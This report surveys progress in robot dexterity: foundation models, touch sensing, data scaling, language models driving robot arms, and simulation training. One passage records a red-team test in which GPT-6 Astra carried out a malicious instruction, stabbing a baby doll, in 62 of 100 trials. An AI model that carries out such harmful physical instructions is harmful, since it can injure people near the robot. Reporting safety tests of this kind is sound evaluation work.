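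A robot with only ordinary cameras would refute that claim if it matched people across a wide range of manual tasks. One demanding task Brooks describes is reaching into a bag's inner pocket, out of sight, and picking out the right object. He also says that the first profitable use of a humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, so a clear commercial success for such a robot before September 2035 would prove him wrong on timing.

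### The Robot Olympics

A partial test came within three months. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, set fifteen household challenges for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. He chose tasks he thought would require advances such as a sense of touch, force feedback or better fingers. Brooks cited them in his essay as things any eight-year-old can do.

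That December, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried them with a robot foundation model, a model already trained on many robot tasks. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presents the work as a test of the paradox. The table shows the hardest task the robot managed in each event under Holson's rules.

| Event | Task | Medal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
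| Doors | Go through a self-closing door | Gold | Keeping the door open on the way through |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out | Silver | Reaching into the sock and pinching the fabric |
| Tools | Open a lock with a key | Gold | Precise alignment and turning the key in the grip |
| Fingertips | Use a dog-waste bag | Silver | Separating the thin edges of the bag |
| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Gold | Handling water, grease and a wet sponge |

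The company trained the model further on each task, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks and about eight for the sock task. On average, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task.

More data would not have helped with the remaining two gold tasks, which failed because of the gripper. It was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules didn't allow.

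The results weaken the case that robots need a sense of touch. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence used none. Cameras on the robot's wrists showed its rubber fingertips bending and the bread squashing under the knife, which let the model estimate force from the images.

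Physical Intelligence's results support the view that data is the main shortage. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier robot training. That model never completed a task and got only 9% of the way through on average. A few hours of practice were enough only for a model that had already learned from a large body of robot data. The company concludes that the paradox is about scarce data, but it has a commercial interest in that view because its business is built on collecting data.

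A 52% success rate is still far below what Brooks means by dexterity, and most people would manage these tasks nearly every time. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to need about ten times more data. The challenges also didn't include anything like Brooks's hidden pocket. Even Figure, which Brooks criticised for relying on video, has since added touch sensors. Its Helix 02 system combines them with cameras in the palms, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

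### Using the paradox in a forecast

For laboratory work, the paradox is most useful as a reason to examine what makes a particular task hard. A forecaster can ask how much robot data exists for the task or similar ones, and whether a camera can see what a person would feel by touch. Based on the Robot Olympics, a forecaster can also ask whether the gripper physically fits.

Moving a standard plate between instruments does well on all three. Pushing a tip onto a pipette is less promising. The parts are small and rigid, so a good seal may show up on camera as little change. A laboratory might still avoid the problem by using a different tool, as Ginkgo did for many of its ingredients when it avoided pipettes.

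The paradox doesn't imply a date for closing the gap, and people who accept it disagree widely about timing. Moravec's forty-year forecast ends in 2028. Brooks expects no profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity before 2035. Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away, but he cut that to at least six after seeing the results of his own challenge.

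## How do robot foundation models work, and what can they do?

Robot foundation models learn general skills from large amounts of video and robot data. Developers can use them as they are or train them further for a particular job. The best ones often succeed in more than 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on. They do much worse on unfamiliar tasks, although in one recent test five demonstrations made up most of the difference.

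### From a camera image to a movement

The standard design is the vision-language-action model (VLA). One of the best-documented examples is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with some frames from the last few seconds. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".
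2. A vision-language model with four billion parameters interprets all this. It had already learned from images and text before it saw any robot data, so it starts with a general knowledge of objects.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, turns that interpretation into a "chunk" of 50 movement commands.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model produces a new chunk from fresh images.

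Most of the company's robots follow 50 commands a second, so the loop repeats every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) also divides the work between a vision-language model, which runs ten times a second, and a separate action network.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which helps when there are several good ways to do something. If some demonstrators reached around a bottle from the left and others from the right, a network that predicted the average of their movements would drive the gripper into the bottle.

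Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into one complete movement. In training, the developers blend a demonstrated movement *a* with random noise *n* to get (1 − *t*)*n* + *ta*, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network is given the blend and learns to estimate *a* − *n*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To produce a movement, the network starts with pure noise and takes a few steps (five in π0.7) in the direction it estimates. Depending on the starting noise, the result may be a path on the left or a path on the right, but it is rarely a mixture of the two.

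Predicting movements in chunks lets the robot move without stopping to wait for each command. π0.7 takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to calculate a chunk, but the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. Chunks also make the robot less likely to start moving around the left of a bottle and then switch to another path. The robot uses only the first part of each chunk because the scene may have changed by the end of it.

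The disadvantage is that the robot reacts more slowly. If a pipette tip slips just after a chunk begins, the robot may carry on for about half a second before the model responds.

### Where the skills come from

The most direct way to teach a robot is to operate it by remote control and record exactly which commands go with which images. But every hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time.

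Video of people working needs no robot, so it is much cheaper to collect than robot data. Ordinary video doesn't record the angles of the fingers, so *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a headset that tracked every joint of the wearer's hands. The dataset contains 829 hours of video covering 194 tabletop tasks, including tying shoelaces.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video, mostly from homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the wrist and finger movements and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The team then added about 50 hours of recordings of people and only four hours of recordings of a robot, all doing the same 344 tasks.

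After this training, the model could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It scored 88% at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles, for which it had one robot demonstration per type of bottle. Models without either the large video collection or the matched recordings failed at both tasks. Human video therefore greatly reduced the need for robot data but didn't eliminate it.

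Robots can also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, in which training favours the actions that lead to better results. Physical Intelligence used this method for π*0.6, released in November 2025, and produced specialist versions for tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. A single model, π0.7, then learned from recordings of the specialists' attempts. It matched their success rates and was faster at assembling boxes and folding the hardest laundry.

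Such recordings include a lot of poor work, which a model might copy. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled them with their speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the model is told to work fast, at quality five, and without mistakes.

The team tested these labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. It trained models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or on all of them. Adding the worse recordings kept improving performance when the models were trained with the labels, but could reduce it when they weren't. This matters for the pace of progress because a company that can learn from clumsy or failed attempts can use nearly everything its robots do as training data.

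### What π0.7 can and can't do

Physical Intelligence has released a new model every few months. The first, π0, came out in October 2024, and by April 2025 π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. In October 2026 the company began letting outside developers train its latest models on data from their own robots.

The main advance in π0.7 is its ability to combine skills in new ways. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the earlier models. It could also do some short tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or pressing the plunger of a French press.

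Longer tasks were harder. In *π0.7* (2026), its announcement of the model, Physical Intelligence reports that when the robot was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The company then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with that model as with the person.

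This kind of coaching could be useful in a laboratory, where a researcher might teach a robot a new procedure by explaining it. It would work only if the robot could already make each movement.

It is hard to tell how new the air fryer task was to the model. After a long search, the company found two training recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks the model has never seen, because there is so much training data. They reasonably argue that recombining familiar pieces is the ability they want, but the test is weaker evidence about movements with no close match in the training data, which may include many laboratory movements.

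The best test of transfer to a new robot was folding a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms called UR5e. The company had collected its folding data mostly on small, light robots and had none from these arms. π0.7 still folded shirts in 80% of attempts. People steering the small robot usually tilted the gripper to pin down the cloth, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

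Ten of the company's most experienced operators then tried to fold a shirt with the UR5e arms for the first time, by remote control. They succeeded in about 81% of attempts, but each made only three, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The operators would surely have done better with their own hands than with heavy, imprecise arms and no practice, so the result doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person.

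Across the tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks. It succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. This is clear progress towards milestone 2, dependable work in an unfamiliar laboratory, but a failure rate of 20% to 40% is still too high to meet it.

### World action models and GR00T 2

A VLA predicts only the robot's movements, while a world action model also predicts how the scene will change. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model predicts both the path of the arm and what the cameras will record as the pieces meet. Predicting the scene lets the model learn from video that contains no robot commands, because the video still shows what happens when a hand pushes, pours or twists.

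The two designs overlap. π0.7 is a VLA, but it can use a separate image model to generate an image of the scene a few seconds ahead, then choose actions to match that image. This was critical when the company asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training data only showed food moving from a fridge to a microwave. A world action model predicts both the future scene and the robot's actions in one system.

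In November 2026, NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a world action model built on its Cosmos models. One of these, Cosmos 3, can generate realistic video and output joint angles and gripper positions, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*.

GR00T 2 learned from about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots and 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers. These figures come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The human video alone would take 46 years to watch nonstop. That is much more than the single year of robot data that Goldberg described in 2025, but a tiny fraction of the 100,000 years that a chatbot's training material represents.

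NVIDIA tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before:

| Demonstrations of each task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company's announcement, instead reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks (80%) at least once without demonstrations. This is a weak measure because one lucky success counts as much as a perfect record, and because more attempts raise the score. A robot with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. On average, GR00T 2 succeeded in only 40% of attempts across all 50 tasks, and in about 50% of attempts on the 40 tasks it completed at least once.

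The 95% figure matters more. Five demonstrations take less than three minutes to record, whereas an engineer might need forty hours to set up a moderately complex protocol on fixed automation. This comparison overstates the robot's advantage, because a protocol contains many tasks and has to work as a whole. Someone also has to be able to demonstrate each task, but only a few times, and laboratories that have no one with the skill could then use the recordings.

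Sometimes the demonstrator doesn't need a robot. According to 易, GR00T 2 learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it by watching people do it, and succeeded 65% of the time. The robot still needed some general movement data of its own.

GR00T 2 does better still when a reasoning model plans its work and checks the results. This way, a robot tried to assemble each of three kinds of toy 100 times, and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each. The test was larger and stricter than most in the field, though it covered only three products. All these results come from NVIDIA, which wants other companies to build on its model.

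### What touch adds

Physical Intelligence's robots managed the Robot Olympics without a sense of touch, but newer experiments suggest that relying on cameras alone limits what a robot can do.

*Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-Touch, a model that interprets touch-sensor signals and passes the result to the model controlling the robot. The team tested it on 26 real tasks chosen because touch matters in them. Three VLAs averaged 45% to 48% without touch and 69% to 73% with LingBot-Touch. A simpler policy improved from 22% to 36%.

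Connecting the sensors directly to the same models, without LingBot-Touch, helped at most about half as much and sometimes made performance worse. The table shows results for one VLA on six of the tasks.

| Task | No touch | Direct sensor signals | LingBot-Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a zip | 11% | 16% | 55% |
| Pulling a spray trigger | 43% | 60% | 88% |
| Taking the cap off a pen | 33% | 48% | 65% |
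| Ejecting a memory card | 34% | 72% | 64% |
| Moving an egg | 65% | 29% | 66% |
| Refilling a pillbox | 23% | 25% | 31% |

Most sensor points give no signal most of the time, and a robot that has seen only 200 demonstrations of a task can't easily learn what signals from the few active ones mean. LingBot-Touch had already learned this from thousands of hours of touch recordings.

The figures are based on 20 attempts for each task, so small differences mean little. They also seem to include partial credit, because the unrounded score for moving an egg with direct signals is 28.75%, which 20 pass-or-fail attempts could not produce.

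The largest gains came at moments that are hard to judge from camera images, such as when a zip engages or a cap breaks loose. Laboratory work has many similar moments, such as sealing a tip onto a pipette. None of the 26 tasks used a pipette, but the results suggest that touch is a promising way to handle these steps. However, the robot still handled small objects badly in the pillbox task.

LingBot-Touch also partly answers Brooks's argument that nobody had a good way to record and store touch. Han and colleagues collected about 5,000 hours of recordings, two thirds of them from people wearing sensor gloves. The sensors worked in three ways, so the team mapped all their signals onto one standard fingertip. The model improved success by 14 to 25 points on a robot hand whose type of sensor was not in the training data.

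Touch can also speed up a robot's reactions. *TouchWorld* (2026) uses it to predict what contact should feel like at the next stage and to make quick corrections while the robot is moving, so the robot is less likely to follow an outdated chunk of actions. It raised average success on six real-robot tasks, including when people disturbed the robot. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a wider shift from using touch only to measure properties such as force and slip to using it throughout learning and control.

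### Does more data reliably help?

If performance improves predictably with data, forecasters can estimate how well future robots will perform from the amount of data companies collect. *EgoScale* provides the clearest evidence of predictable improvement. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, then measured how well each predicted people's hand movements in videos it had not seen.

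The error fell by almost the same amount each time the data doubled. The published formula is *L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*, where *L* is the average squared error and *D* is the amount of video in hours. This would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible, so *D* is probably meant to be in thousands of hours. If so, the error fell from 0.024 to about 0.015 over the range tested.

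The team also tested the models on a real robot, because a model that can predict movements in a video may not be able to make them. The five tasks included unscrewing a bottle cap and using a syringe to move liquid between two tubes. Average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000, or nine to ten percentage points for each doubling.

These scores give credit for partly finished tasks, so they are higher than the share of attempts that fully succeeded. The robot also received 100 demonstrations of most tasks, so the experiment shows that human video helps a robot learn from demonstrations, but not that it can replace them. The trend on real robots is also much less precise than the formula for the error, because it is based on about 20 attempts per task and only five amounts of data.

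In NVIDIA's tests of GR00T 2, more human video also raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Han and colleagues found that one VLA's success on five tasks rose from 70% to 82% as LingBot-Touch's training data grew from 1,000 to 5,000 hours, but the last 1,000 hours added less than one percentage point. They used a small version of the model. A larger version kept improving on other measures, so model size may have to grow along with the data.

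The trend in *EgoScale* must flatten before about three million hours of data, where the error would otherwise reach zero. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond the range of their data. Even while the trend holds, each new gain requires twice as much data as the last.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data, the model became much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random fifth harmed performance far less. The largest category in *EgoScale*'s video was retail and consumer goods, followed by fashion, repairs and food. Another 20,000 hours of the same mixture might teach a robot less about pipetting than a much smaller collection recorded in laboratories.

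## Can general-purpose language models control robots?

General-purpose language models can now control robot arms to do simple jobs, though their developers did not build them for robotics. They improved sharply in autumn 2026. They are still slow, often pausing for several seconds before each movement, and they have trouble with tight fits and delicate contact.

### Ways to connect a model to a robot

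A language model can write a program that controls the robot. Like a program written by an engineer, it finds an object in the camera images, plans a path and moves the arm. The model writes the program beforehand, so the model's speed hardly matters once the robot starts. But the program has to allow for everything that might happen, and it can only be as precise as the software that locates the objects.

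A model can also choose from a menu of ready-made movements. Google's SayCan worked this way in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). To clean up a spill, the language model would list steps such as finding a rag and going to the spill, and other software carried them out. The model has to respond only once per step, and the precision comes from the ready-made movements, but the robot can do only what is on the menu.

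In direct control, the model looks at camera images and specifies the gripper's next position. Ordinary software then works out how far to turn each joint. This is how people have mostly used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model has to judge distances from images and respond before every movement. An arm bolted to a bench can stay still between commands, but a legged robot falls over if they come too slowly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second. The models tested in the paper took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, even without reasoning first.

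In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared all three methods on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder test, it had to pick out a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

Code written by Astra succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. When Astra instead chose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of the easier scenes. With direct control, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes.

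The code was good at finding the right object but almost always failed on unusual shapes such as clamps, because it had to cover each case in advance. A model that directs every movement can choose a grip based on how the clamp looks.

Code written with a language model can do much better than this. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on ACE-CaP-0, a project that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot. The programs then ran without any model and succeeded in 92% of trials. Poor results from one set of programs are therefore weak evidence against the whole method. The two projects used different tasks and robots, so their results don't show why one did so much better.

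### July 2026: direct control mostly fails

In July, a team from Anthropic and its collaborators (Berman et al.) published tests of twelve models from five developers. Most of the robots were simulated. In one test, the models had to use a robot arm to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When they controlled the arm directly, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many models completed none.

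A small aid raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. It let the models move a marker over the image from the gripper's camera and find out what was under it and how far away it was. Giving the Claude models more time to reason made no major difference. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been judging where things were rather than working out what to do.

The team also let the models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than with direct control. But on the standard tasks, they all did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because they overrode movements that would have worked.

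Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete by itself, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of these. However, the general model was not yet good at recognising when to let the specialised model work without intervention.

Progress between model generations was already fast. Mythos Preview scored 0.389 on a combined measure of most of the tests, compared with 0.115 for Claude Opus 4.

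### September 2026: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did not present Astra as a robotics model. Its demonstrations included detailed 3D models of a house and a car transmission, and Williams recounts that this spatial skill led people to try it on robots. In a widely shared video, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra looked at each painting through a camera and improved on it in the next.

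The most informative early trials came from Robocurve, a public benefit corporation which, according to the start-up investor Y Combinator, measures how well AI systems and robots do real tasks. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that in these trials Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

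With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100% for the block and from 1% to 32% for the puzzle piece, but the difference between the tasks is far too large to be chance. The robot can be off by several centimetres and still get the block into the bowl, but it has to align the puzzle piece closely with the slot and have some control over how hard the piece presses. Many laboratory jobs, such as putting a tube in a rack, are more like the puzzle.

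Astra also learned a task by watching a video. Wenli Xiao, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded a person doing a new task, and Astra then did the same task with a robot arm on its first try. One demonstration doesn't show how often this would work, but it suggests that a laboratory might teach a general model a procedure without collecting robot data.

Robocurve also tested whether Astra would follow malicious instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll. 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026) reports that Astra completed the harmful task in 62 of 100 trials. Astra may have attempted the task and failed in some of the other trials, so 62% is a lower limit on how often it tried.

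Researchers soon tested Astra more widely. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot combined it with π0.5, the VLA from Physical Intelligence. Astra corrected the robot's target and moved the robot into a good starting position, and π0.5 then handled the contact. The combination succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of tasks from RoboDojo, a robot benchmark.

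Galbot's team also tried robot hands with several fingers. Astra and a learned policy together succeeded in five of ten trials, but Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers when it had to turn an object in the hand without the policy's help. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that another early evaluation, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), similarly found Astra good at understanding what a task required but limited in precise control.

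### November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

The clearest evidence of progress since September comes from Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks that the robotics company XDOF runs on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). XDOF ran each task 30 times, so the improvement is measured over 480 attempts.

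GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, a task models had failed in all 143 previous valid attempts. It also did better at tasks that require some understanding of physics, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. Still, it failed in more than half of its attempts.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out in the same month. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compared the two on a simulated humanoid robot. The firm had previewed a test with physical robot arms in October. In the simulated version, each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with a different room, lighting and layout.

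GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. The last task requires precision, so a language model can sometimes manage tight fits, at least in simulation and after practice.

Every model failed at other everyday jobs. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end.

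### Why the published scores disagree

Reported success rates for language models controlling robots range from 0% to about 99%. Most of this variation comes from differences in the tasks, the robots and the scoring.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a simulated version and a physical version, and reports two numbers for each. The simulated version has 42 tasks for a pair of robot arms, which test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar instructions. The physical version has 18 tasks that differ from the simulated ones, divided among three kinds of two-armed robot. A simulation result is therefore not an estimate of how the same model would do on the physical tasks.

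The score, unlike the success rate, gives credit for partial progress. In early July, the best specialised model on the simulated version had a score of 13.07 and a success rate of 8.8%. On the physical version, the best was π0.5, with a score of 22.9 and a success rate of 12.8%. Someone who compared one model's score with another's success rate could easily rank them wrongly.

RoboDojo also tested expert operators steering the same robots. They succeeded in 76% of the simulated attempts, so a model with that score would match them in simulation. They succeeded in all of the physical attempts, including putting tubes into narrow holes, a task at which π0.5 succeeded once in ten attempts.

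Astra briefly led the RoboDojo rankings, according to Williams. Galbot's 48% isn't comparable to the 8.8% because it covers only some of the tasks and was achieved partly with π0.5.

NVIDIA provides another comparison, made only in simulation. On a benchmark for handling objects, an agent running the general-purpose model Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, while specialised robot models reached 51.0%. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) takes these figures from a Fortune report.

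Results were more mixed in RoboColiseum, another simulation. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led the four general models with an overall score of 76.28%, just ahead of Astra's 75.99%. The general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. But a specialised model, Paimon, beat all four at general handling, which includes opening doors and pouring.

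| Test | Robot and tasks | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve | Real arm, block into bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 95% success |
| Robocurve | Real arm, puzzle piece into slot | GPT-6 Astra | 10% success |
| Ember-0 | Real pair of arms, 16 tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% success |
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid, 10 tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% success; score of 71.0 with partial credit |
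| NVIDIA's comparison | Simulated handling of objects | GPT-6 Astra | 74.8% success |
| RoboDojo, July | Simulated pair of arms, 42 tasks | Best specialised model | 8.8% success; score of 13.07 with partial credit |

The highest figure, about 99%, is the least useful. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, wrote that switching his laboratory's robot software to Astra took "all benchmarks" to that level overnight, according to 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*. That may be true of his group's benchmarks, but it is not true of robot tasks in general. Ember-0's 41.2% is a better guide to what the latest models can do with real objects, because it covers varied tasks and counts only full successes.

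### Delay and cost

Berman and colleagues found that a model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two images without reasoning. With a lot of reasoning, it typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

Galbot's team had Astra control a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, for a total wait of about 2.8 hours. The walk was possible only because the simulation paused during each call.

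An arm needs far fewer decisions, but it can still take a long time. In one RoboColiseum experiment, the complete system averaged 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the averages rose to 35.6 decisions and 58.3 minutes. Better sensors and feedback can therefore save time even if the model gets no faster.

Estimates of the cost vary even more:

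- Robocurve's trials cost $0.94 a run with GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Robots*.
- Toloka paid about $5 for each attempt with direct control.
- Galbot's direct control used 1.13 billion tokens, the units of text and images that developers charge for, over 50 attempts. That is about 23 million tokens per attempt.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard input price of $10 per million tokens, so 23 million tokens would cost about $230 at that rate. The actual cost may have been very different, because OpenAI has separate prices for output and for input the model has already processed. Letting π0.5 do part of the work cut the number of tokens by 45%.

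Even at $5 per object moved, a protocol with 100 such movements would cost $500 in model fees, and a person could do most of them in a few seconds each. Direct control makes more sense for a job that a laboratory does once, or for an unexpected problem such as a fallen tube.

For repeated work, having the model write a program is faster and cheaper. The ACE-CaP-0 programs needed no model while they ran, so they avoided both the delay and the fees. The coding agent in *WetRobo* was very slow the first time it opened an incubator door but quick when it repeated the job. A laboratory could use direct control to work out a new task, then turn the successful movements into code.

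### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Some researchers expect general models to take over robot control. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movements. OpenAI seems to agree, since in November it broke up its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into groups that work on its general models, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026).

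The speed of improvement supports this view. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's success rate on Ember-0 in two months, and Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in a combined index of robot benchmarks. General models also benefit from the money their developers spend on other uses, such as coding, while a robotics company has to pay for its own robot data.

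Specialised models can perform much worse when their surroundings change. When Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting and clutter in RoboDojo's simulated scenes, the score of the leading model on those tasks fell from 21.98 to 1.57. General models might avoid this weakness because they have seen a much wider range of scenes, but RoboColiseum found that noisy or partly blocked camera images hurt the performance of all four general models it tested.

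Other researchers expect a general model to do the planning and a specialised one to move the robot. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow and doesn't react well to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on the robot, so the robot would need a smaller model in case the internet connection failed. Russ Tedrake of MIT, whom O'Shei cites, says that companies with robots in factories collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.

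This division already works in practice, for example in Galbot's combination of Astra and π0.5. RoboColiseum's results suggest that it makes sense because the general models were better at understanding the task and the specialised model was better at handling objects. π0.7 is also faster, since it can calculate a whole chunk of movements in about a tenth of a second, while a general model usually needs at least several seconds to choose one.

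The disagreement is partly about whether large models can become fast enough. Larger models have tended to be slower. RT-2, the first VLA, was a language model that Google trained further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Its largest version was the most capable, but it could give only one to three commands a second. Later VLAs such as π0.7 are much smaller.

A developer could also use a large model to train a small one. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) cites Guava, a project that tries to compress the abilities of leading models into a compact robot controller. If this works well, both sides could claim to have been right, because a specialised model might still move the robot but would have learned its skills from a general model instead of a robotics company's data.

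For now, the evidence favours dividing the work between general and specialised models wherever a robot has to react quickly or control its force. General models may overtake specialised ones sooner on slow, varied jobs, where understanding the situation matters more than speed. The prediction that general models will take over completely would be much more credible if one of them matched the best specialised models at inserting tight-fitting parts and pouring on real robots, without long pauses.

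Berman and colleagues name laboratory automation as a plausible use for an arm controlled by a language model. Some laboratory tasks, such as picking up a tube from a rack, can wait while the model computes the next movement. Drawing up liquid needs continuous control, because the plunger has to rise slowly and steadily while the tip stays just below the surface. A laboratory could avoid that problem by having the model position the tip and a motorised pipette control the plunger.

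## How much can simulation speed up progress?

Simulation can probably speed up progress a lot on tasks with rigid objects, such as putting tubes in racks, but much less on tasks with liquids or living cells. Developers can use it mainly to give a robot a great deal of practice cheaply and to test a policy thousands of times before trying it on real equipment. Both depend on how closely the simulation matches reality.

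### One training cycle

Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, taught a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. All of the training took place in simulation:

1. **Build the scene.** The team modelled the robot, the tables and the objects. To match the robot's real fingers, it repeated the same grasp on the real hand and the simulated one, then adjusted the simulated joints until they moved alike.
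2. **Train a "teacher" policy.** The teacher learned by trial and error, with information that a real robot would lack, such as the exact position of every object. Most attempts at such a long job fail early, so the team started many of them partway through, using moments from 200 human demonstrations. This raised success in simulation from below 10% to nearly 95%.
3. **Train a "student" policy.** The student learned to copy the teacher using only camera images and the robot's own joint readings. Meanwhile, software randomly changed the lighting, materials, camera position and sensor delays. Other projects also vary friction and weight. A policy that copes with all these variations has a better chance of coping with the real world.
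4. **Try it on a real robot.** The robot succeeded in 54 of 59 attempts, with no further training. A person with over 1,000 hours of practice at steering the robot succeeded every time, and one with about an hour of practice succeeded 73% of the time.

Simulators produce practice quickly because they run many copies of a scene in parallel. NVIDIA reports more than 150,000 frames a second for one handling task in Isaac Lab, its robot-training software. If a robot takes 50 control steps a second, that is about 50 minutes of practice for every second of real time.

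### Why walking came first

Simulation was already the standard way to train walking robots by 2025, according to Xue and colleagues, while most robots still learned to handle objects from real demonstrations.

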